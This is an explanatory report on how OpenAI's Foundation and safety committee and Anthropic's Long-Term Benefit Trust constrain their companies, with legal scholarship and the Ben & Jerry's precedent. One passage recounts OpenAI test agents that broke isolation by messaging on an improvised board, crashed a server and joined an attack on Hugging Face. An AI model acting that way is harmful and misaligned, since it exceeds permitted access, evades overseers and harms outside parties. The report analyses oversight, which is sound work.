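The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors through a special class of stock, Class N, and can remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell the company, or create other shares that vote on directors. These protections apply as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock.

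Other investors can act against the directors only by voting to remove them. Removing a director takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal and every share had one vote, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Other investors could therefore put pressure on a cautious board, but they would find it very hard to take control of it, at least until new share issues shrink the Foundation's stake.

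The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the most important body for safety methods. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The PBC must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

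In principle, this committee could keep a chatbot's safety filter in use when the product team wanted to remove it. But outsiders can't tell how far its authority extends. Neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers is public, and OpenAI has not said which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

The agreements create several duties, and different people can enforce them.

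| Duty | Who owes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the mission | The Foundation's directors | Either attorney general |
| Consider only the mission on safety and security | The PBC's directors | The Foundation, by replacing them, and shareholders in court |
| Obtain the committee's approval | The PBC | The Foundation, under the contract |
| Keep California's terms, such as a yearly public report | OpenAI | California's attorney general, in a San Francisco court |
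| Stop competing and assist a safer project | The PBC, as a principle | Probably nobody directly |

If the PBC's directors released a dangerous model for revenue, the attorneys general would have no general power to sue them, but could act against the Foundation's directors for failing to stop the release or for keeping the people responsible in office. To win, the attorneys general would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors had neglected their own duty, which is harder than showing that the release was a mistake.

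California's agreement makes oversight more regular. Senior managers of the PBC must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a cut in its rights. The notice gives the state time to ask a court to intervene, but not a veto. The Foundation must also pay for the attorney general's experts, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's consent.

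The Charter's promise to stop and assist gained less legal protection. The PBC has adopted the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, which an attorney in Jennings's office called a key concession. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the PBC legally. An attorney general might still cite the promise as evidence of what the mission means.

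### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation can restrain the PBC only if its directors are willing to, and in September 2026 nine of its ten directors also sat on the PBC's board. Kolter was the only exception. A director who approves a risky launch on the PBC's board is then supposed to judge that decision against the mission as a director of the Foundation. The agreement with California requires directors with both roles to take yearly training, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide.

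Many directors have outside reasons to want OpenAI to prosper. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, head companies that are OpenAI customers. California requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies.

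If most of the Foundation's directors put the PBC first, the Foundation's power would mainly protect the company's current leaders against outside shareholders. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. Such rights can protect a board from investors whether the board is cautious or reckless.

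OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, and on 9 September 2026 it chose the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, because only two of 11 directors now serve the Foundation alone, and suggests it may be a publicity move. But Christiano knows the technical risks well, and the coalition had asked for expertise, among other things. He can ask questions that other directors might not think of, although he and Kolter would need four more votes for a majority.

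Even a director who serves only the Foundation has a financial conflict of interest, because most of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. Its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation receives additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A delay that protects the public could therefore shrink its budget for curing diseases, and a well-meaning director might give that loss too much weight.

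Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, so it does little to support the case for nonprofit control. Musk's lawsuit produced better evidence.

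### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning its founding mission and profiting from it. His legal claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets for something other than their purpose. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed both claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested an appeal would face difficulties, according to Fortune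 (2026).

The verdict that Musk waited too long to sue leaves open whether OpenAI's leaders breached a charitable trust by building a for-profit business, and whether they enriched themselves unjustly. The jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a competing company should have barred him from suing. OpenAI won the case without a ruling that its conduct was faithful to its mission. The verdict also does not settle whether an attorney general could bring a similar claim.

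### What the safety committee has done

Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said that nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority. This is the clearest evidence that part of OpenAI's nonprofit has successfully slowed the business down for safety.

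Kolter's testimony is still thin evidence. He spoke under oath, but the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The delays may have happened before the October 2025 agreements, since the committee already had its powers by that time. If managers readily accepted a delay, the company may also have given up little by waiting. No public record shows the committee cancelling a release outright or overruling managers who wanted to go ahead.

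OpenAI's best-known delay can't be credited to the committee either. On 28 September 2026, the company postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, about a week after it had paused training of its most advanced models. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the danger of unauthorized behaviour. The company attributed the decision to its researchers' concerns, and the article does not mention the committee. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump, while the whole industry was under pressure to slow down.

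The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face was a harder test of the committee's oversight. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. In May, agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that they did not have to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible.

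The committee's duties include overseeing how OpenAI develops models, so these decisions appear to fall under its oversight. But its explicit power is to halt releases, and the danger here came from models that were still being tested. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June, when it might have prevented the attack. A committee that learns of problems only when a model is ready for release will miss dangers that arise during training and testing.

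Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that they had any staff of their own. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The agreement with California requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and technology it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what that includes. The Foundation can therefore get the committee more staff if it is short of them. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. If the other directors see their roles the same way, they are unlikely to ask for a large team of inspectors.

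### The delayed share listing

In September 2026, OpenAI ruled out a stock market listing that year, while Altman was warning of safety risks (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). He told Fortune that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that the listing was now expected in the first half of 2027 (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

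OpenAI may have postponed its listing for commercial reasons as well as safety. EconoTimes also reported that the company had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it hoped. Nothing public suggests that the Foundation or its safety committee made the decision to postpone.

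A listing would not necessarily weaken the Foundation's legal control, because the PBC can't issue other shares that vote on directors without the Foundation's written consent. But the Foundation's board could give that consent, or give up some of the Foundation's rights, to make the shares easier to sell. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that both the special stock and the committee's contract will survive the listing. The listing might at least make the contract public, because companies generally have to disclose important agreements to investors.

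## Control by a trust: Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than a nonprofit parent, guards Anthropic's mission. It has up to five trustees, who together hold a single share in the company, receive none of its profits and elect most of its directors. The trustees have no general veto over model releases, so their influence depends mainly on the directors they choose. Since the company's listing in November 2026, they have shared power over the board with Anthropic's seven co-founders.

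### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people. A grandmother might leave shares in trust for her grandson's education, and he could sue if the trustee spent the money on something else. In a purpose trust, the trustees must use the property for a stated purpose. Because there are no beneficiaries to sue them, the trust agreement usually names someone else who can.

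John Morley of Yale Law School and the lawyers David Berger and Amy Simmerman helped Anthropic design its trust and described it in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees' purpose matches the company's, which is to combine profit with the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic can enforce this purpose, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but these are also the parties whose wishes the trustees may have to resist. Morley, Berger and Simmerman mention no public official who can enforce it, whereas two attorneys general can act against the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit.

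At first, the trust's Class T stock let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. The company also created a board seat for investors in that year's and later funding rounds.

Anthropic picked the first trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. They can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need, but the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

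Anthropic also has to warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's pre-listing certificate of incorporation, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The warning gives the trustees time to ask their directors to object, but it doesn't give them a right to refuse. It's unclear whether the requirement covers an ordinary launch, in which customers use a model but Anthropic keeps the weights.

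### Who the trustees have been

The first five trustees came mostly from charities, policy research and AI safety. They included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, who heads the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. Both left within a year. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was the only one of the five still a trustee at the listing. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

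The other trustees at the listing were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

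Cuéllar's move shows a limit to the trustees' independence. They have no financial stake in Anthropic while they serve, but a trustee who hopes for a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's judgment, and few people know both AI policy and the law as well as he does. Still, a waiting period before former trustees could join the company would address this concern.

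### A majority that lasted about a month

The trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026, well before the four-year deadline. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's other three appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur.

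Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate in force at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie. So for more than four months, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but the directors it had chosen could have lost a divided vote. The trustees could have filled the seat themselves, so the weakness here was in how they used their rights.

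### Shares and votes at the listing

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 came to 1.127 billion shares, including all the extra shares that the banks managing the sale had an option to buy, according to Anthropic. At $83 each, the shares were worth about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold stock.

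Hardly any of this money bought influence over the board. The seven companies received Class N stock, which normally has no vote. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, and their shares are also Class N. They have other leverage, however. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though this doesn't show that any supplier has used those terms to press for a decision.

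The founders jointly own a company that holds their Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote however much stock Anthropic issues. Their Class A shares make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic. If they give away 80% of their holdings, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still have a majority of the general vote.

A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders, Lichtenberg reports. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. If only three remain, two people could control a majority of the votes in Anthropic, which is worth more than a trillion dollars.

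Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would slow a hostile takeover, because a bidder couldn't replace all the directors at one annual meeting. Because the trust's Class T share has no expiry date, Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave.

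Class E stock lets Anthropic employees vote on a limited set of matters, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as specified protections. These votes could matter a great deal if the founders wanted to end the trust.

### Who fills the seven seats

NPR reports that the trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors and that the founders effectively control the other three. By contrast, Ortutay reports for the Associated Press that the trust elects three directors directly and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

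The two reports are compatible. NPR counts the directors whom the trust elects, while Ortutay distinguishes the one it can't choose alone from the rest. Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, in which the trust has four seats and one requires an extra approval, supports this. Anthropic also qualifies the trust's power in its October prospectus, writing that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove these directors.

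| Seats | Who elects the director | Who can block the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| One | The trust | The nominating committee |
| Three | Holders of Class F and Class A stock | The founders, with 50.1% of the vote |

The trust and the founders can therefore each count on three votes on the board. The seventh director needs both sides' approval to take office, and neither side alone can remove that director. If the two sides disagree, the seventh director could cast the deciding vote.

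Nasdaq normally requires a listed company's nominating committee to be independent, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's power over the board has thus helped a founder gain a position where she can help block one of the trust's choices.

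Boards usually appoint their own committees, so four directors who sided with the trust might be able to change the committee's membership, unless Anthropic's rules prevent it. But they would need the seventh director's vote, and the committee has a say in choosing that director.

### How the trust can end

From the start, Anthropic built a termination clause into the trust, under which a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company's lawyers called the clause a failsafe, and critics call it a kill switch. The required majority would grow over time, but the founding lawyers did not give the percentages in their public account.

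The Longterm Wiki gives one threshold as 75% of the voting power before November 2025, with an alternative route that depended on majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. A report before the listing gave 85% of shareholders' votes. The two figures fit the design if the threshold rose from 75% to 85% in November 2025. After the listing, NPR reported a new rule that ending the trust requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights.

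| Period | What it took to override the trustees |
|---|---|
| 2023 to November 2025 | 75% of the voting power, or the alternative route |
| November 2025 to the listing | 85% of shareholders' votes |
| Since the listing | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders |

The new rule protects the trust much better against outside investors. Even if every public shareholder wanted to end the trust, a single founder could block it. The rule also makes a takeover harder, because a bidder who bought all the Class A stock on the market would still have to deal with the trust.

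The trust may now be weaker against the founders. Under the 85% rule, anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes could save it. Now, if all seven founders agree, they need only a simple majority to join them. Requiring unanimity offers some protection, since people who have worked together for years can still disagree about a dangerous model, but it offers little in a dispute where all seven are on the same side.

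Whether the founders can end the trust by themselves depends on how Anthropic counts the shareholders' votes. If the Class F share had its usual 50.1%, they could, and the second condition would have no effect. But Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees. Most likely, the usual founders' majority does not apply to this decision and employees vote on it through their Class E stock, which would let them either help abolish the trust or help block its abolition.

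For years, outsiders had trouble judging these arrangements. AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies, complained early on that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no provision in the certificate for overriding the trust and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Anthropic was then asking the public to rely on the trust without publishing the terms for dismissing it.

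### When trustees want a delay and founders do not

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and plans to release it in two weeks. An outside evaluator finds that the model gives useful help with biological weapons. The trustees want a six-month delay to improve the safeguards, while all seven founders think the existing safeguards are good enough.

The trustees must first learn of the finding. They can request the evaluator's report or an outside review of Anthropic's own risk assessment. The safety policy would require the trustees' approval if that assessment relied mainly on the danger from rivals' models, but the founders could avoid that requirement by relying on a different argument, such as the strength of the safeguards.

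The trustees can advise Dario Amodei to delay a release, but he does not have to agree. According to Popular AI, the prospectus explicitly states that the trust has no authority over daily management and strategy. The final decision does not clearly belong to the board either. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule leaving such releases to the directors. In practice, then, the managers can proceed with a release unless somebody stops them.

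The trustees' best option is to ask the directors they elected to call an urgent board meeting. A board can overrule its chief executive, and the directors of a public benefit corporation can lawfully put public safety ahead of six months' revenue. But directors owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgment, so the trustees can't tell Hastings or Narasimhan how to vote.

If all four trust-elected directors favour a delay, it passes by four votes to three. If one of them, the seventh director, sides with the founders instead, it fails by the same margin. If that seat is empty, the vote is tied, and the chief executive would decide if the tie-breaking rule from before the listing still applies. Bilanz's October article *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions. It can stop a release like this one only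 if the directors it elected are willing to do so and have enough votes.

If they lose because one of the three directors chosen solely by the trust agrees with the founders, the trustees can replace that director and ask for another vote. But finding a qualified successor within two weeks would be difficult, and a candidate who had promised to vote for the delay would make a poor independent director. If the seventh director is the obstacle, the trustees need the consent of a committee that includes a founder to make a replacement.

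If the delay passes, the founders can't use their 50.1% to dismiss the directors who voted for it, because the Class F share gives them no power over the trust's seats. They can try to change the seventh director's mind. They can also threaten to resign or appeal to the staff, as Altman's allies did at OpenAI, or try to end the trust, after which shareholders would presumably elect the whole board and the founders would control it.

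That last route is slow, because a listed company usually needs weeks to organize a shareholder vote, and the board's decision would stand in the meantime. If the trustees had asked for a two-month delay, it might be nearly over before the founders could remove them. The termination clause is therefore more useful as a threat than as a way to keep one launch on schedule. Trustees who know that the founders and staff are united may ask for less, or for nothing, and outsiders would never see the disagreement.

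Financial pressure would probably not force the founders' decision about a six-month delay. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. That is well below the $117 billion the company expected to keep from the share sales, and it would also continue to earn revenue from its older models. It could still lose customers and fall behind its competitors during the delay.

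If the managers release the model before the directors can meet, the board can still order the company to withdraw it, because Anthropic does not normally give customers its models' weights. Withdrawal can't undo any help the model has already given. OpenAI's safety committee is better placed to act in time, because it can halt a release directly without first winning a vote on the company's board.

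### What the trust is known to have done

Choosing directors is the trust's best-documented activity. In October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two directors chosen by the trust, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. Neither is an AI specialist, but Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he should be used to products having to wait until the tests are complete.

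The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks. The best-known example is the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because the model was unusually good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that could use it to make their software more secure.

That decision shows that Anthropic will sometimes restrict a valuable product, and the trustees may have made it easier to do so. But it is weak evidence of the trustees' power, because there is no public sign that the founders wanted a wider release. Advice that managers are glad to accept does not show whether the trustees could overrule them, and no known case has tested this.

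### The designers' defence and its critics

Morley, Berger and Simmerman defend the trust as a way to restrain a powerful technology before the law does. They report that the founders believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, so the company needed a structure that investors would accept. Trustees can influence the company by choosing directors, without running it themselves. Annual terms make the trustees answer to one another, and their right to information should keep them from relying on what managers choose to tell them.

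They defend the termination clause on similar grounds. Nobody had tried such a trust at an AI company, and without a failsafe, investors would have had no remedy if the trustees proved incompetent. Raising the threshold over time was meant to strengthen the commitment as the technology became more powerful and people gained experience with the trust. All three worked for Anthropic on the design, so they are hardly neutral, but the argument is sensible, because an untested trust is easier to accept if there is some way to correct a mistake.

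The listing changed that bargain. In a prospectus passage that KSL quotes, Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Giving all seven founders a veto over the trust's abolition protects the mission from investors if that description is right, but if the founders are the ones who need restraining, the same rule gives them the means to remove the restraint.

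Tallarita worries about an alliance between founders and staff. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, an average of nearly $44 million each. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. Individual holdings vary widely, and many employees joined because they care about safety, so they may well side with the trustees. But doing so would go against their own financial interest, which is the conflict that the trustees' independence was meant to avoid.

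Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley doubts that choosing directors gives the trustees enough control. He told Ortutay that the trustees can't determine everyday decisions, that removing directors takes effort, and that they may not be able to remove a majority. The delayed release supports each of these points, but it also suggests that his objection depends on who the seventh director is. If that director were cautious, the trust's supporters could stop a launch without replacing anyone.

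Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. He notes that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Earlier trustees chose the current ones, which has put some distance between the trustees and the founders. Choosing their own successors can also reproduce the original group's outlook, and no outsider can correct that.

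Mowshowitz objects that, judging by its trustees' expertise, the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its membership at the listing supports his objection. Bernanke knows how institutions behave in a crisis, Fontaine knows national security, and Stubbs can read technical evidence critically. But none of the four trustees has made a career of AI safety, which the prospectus lists first among the trust's intended fields of expertise. The trustees can ask Anthropic to pay for advisers, but advisers can't vote. The trustees could fill the empty fifth seat with someone able to judge whether an evaluator's finding justifies a delay.

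## Whether mission guardians can hold against investors, founders and staff

A trustee who recognizes that a model is dangerous still has to act on that judgment against pressure from investors, founders and staff. Legal scholars have made two opposing criticisms of mission guardians such as Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors. One is that guardians will do too little, because people the company can't do without will wear them down. The other, whose main evidence comes from an ice cream company, is that guardians will do too much, because they answer to nobody and can damage both the company and its mission.

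### Why guardians may do too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. A bidder may offer a high price for a company because it plans to run the company less scrupulously. Small shareholders sell because no single one of them can settle the outcome, so none feels responsible for it. Managers who want to stay in charge foresee this and become less scrupulous themselves.

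OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent such drift by limiting shareholders' power. According to the note, they were guarding against the wrong people. Employees and technology suppliers with large equity stakes, whom it calls "superstakeholders", want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. Together with Weiss's work on informal control, this gives an argument in five steps:

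1. A frontier developer depends on money, computing power, researchers and sometimes a star founder, none of which it can quickly replace.
2. The people who supply these things mostly gain from fast growth, often because the company pays them in stock.
3. They can withhold what they supply, and no board vote can make them continue.
4. Guardians would rather have an imperfect company than none.
5. Guardians therefore give way, and the mission weakens.

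The events of November 2023 at OpenAI support the first three steps. According to the note, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. Weiss describes quieter pressure from venture capitalists, who invest in instalments. If they refuse to pay the next one, other investors take it as a warning.

Weiss supports the fourth step with a worked example. A start-up is nearly out of cash, and its guardian wants to add a safety feature that would raise the product's value to society by 10 units. The investor threatens to let the company fail unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature.

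| Value without the feature | Value with it | Guardian's choice if free | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without it (5) | 10 |

In the last row, even an honest, sincere guardian gives in, because an imperfect product is still better for society than none. Only a guardian who put minimizing risk above everything else could ignore the threat, and Weiss thinks such a guardian would serve society badly in other decisions.

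The example assumes that the guardian believes the investor's threat. But an investor who lets a company fail loses its own stake, so a guardian can sometimes refuse and expect the investor to back down. The threat is also weaker when the company needs the cash less. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so no single investor can now ruin it by withholding money, though suppliers of computing power and departing researchers could still do it great harm.

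The fifth step goes further than the evidence. The note describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation, and Weiss warns that two companies are too small a sample to generalize from. Roberto Tallarita wrote in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". That seems about right, though these structures don't always fail. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, has obtained at least two delays. It is more defensible to claim that guardians win when the people they depend on agree with them or don't much mind.

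### Why guardians may do too much

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that guardians may do too little but think scholars have overlooked the opposite danger. Their argument has four steps:

1. Benefiting society, unlike making a profit, has no agreed measure, so a company can't reward guardians for achieving it.
2. Guardians choose their own successors, and investors can't dismiss them.
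3. Guardians therefore lose little if they misread the mission or overestimate their own power.
4. Sooner or later, some of them will take a drastic step that harms investors and sets the mission back as well.

Fried and Reiter call this combination of harms "double trouble". They know of only three companies that have had both profit-seeking investors and guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with those investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They find double trouble at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023.

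They don't claim that guardians always fail. They doubt that OpenAI's directors will confront the business again in the near future, partly because engineers could take any abandoned project to another company. They expect the risk of a confrontation to grow as the directors and circumstances change. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, nobody could have guessed what the subsidiary's directors would care about 21 years later.

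Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers, but he does not name the dispute or the side that called him. The paper's history relies largely on court filings and press reports that others can check, so the disclosure is mainly a reason to be wary of its stronger adjectives, such as "spectacular" for the failure at Ben & Jerry's.

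### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive causes as well as ice cream. Its share price halved between 1993 and 1999, which attracted buyers. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) reports that in 2000 the board accepted $43.60 a share from Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, after a group led by Cohen had offered $38.

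Unilever agreed to unusual terms, under which nine of the subsidiary's 11 directors would be independent and choose their own successors. They received "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and they could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept responsibility for finance and operations. Van den Hoek points out that the agreement had no guidelines for resolving conflicts between these powers. A licence to sell ice cream abroad, for example, concerns both the brand and the business.

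For two decades, the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever dropped the plan, according to the directors' later lawsuit. At other times the directors considered suing.

The arrangement broke down over Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s and also sold it in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In 2020 the directors told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements, but Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel. On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief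 executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the directors told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

Fried and Reiter describe the damage to Unilever. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. Zinger and some of Unilever's investors sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Unilever's market value fell very quickly by almost $10 billion. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had urged the company to end the boycott, joined its board in July 2022, and two months later the chief executive announced his retirement.

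Unilever had meanwhile overridden the directors. In June 2022 it settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, which let him sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely. The directors sued, and in a settlement that December Unilever promised to buy from Palestinian almond farmers and give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of censoring their statements and withholding money it had promised.

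In December 2025, Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum retroactively limited the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's to nine years of service, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only two company appointees on the board.

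A federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth on 21 August 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments. Days later, according to Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn* (2026), Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper, while the company said they followed the merger agreement.

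### How much the ice cream case proves

The case clearly shows that guardians can cause an owner years of trouble, but how much money they cost Unilever is much harder to say. The $10 billion fall was about 6% of the company's value. Unilever released disappointing results at around the same time, and the headline of the news story that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of stock, less than 0.1% of the company. The chief executive had also recently failed in a bid for part of the drug company GSK. The boycott probably contributed to all these troubles, but Fried and Reiter do not separate its effect from those of the other causes.

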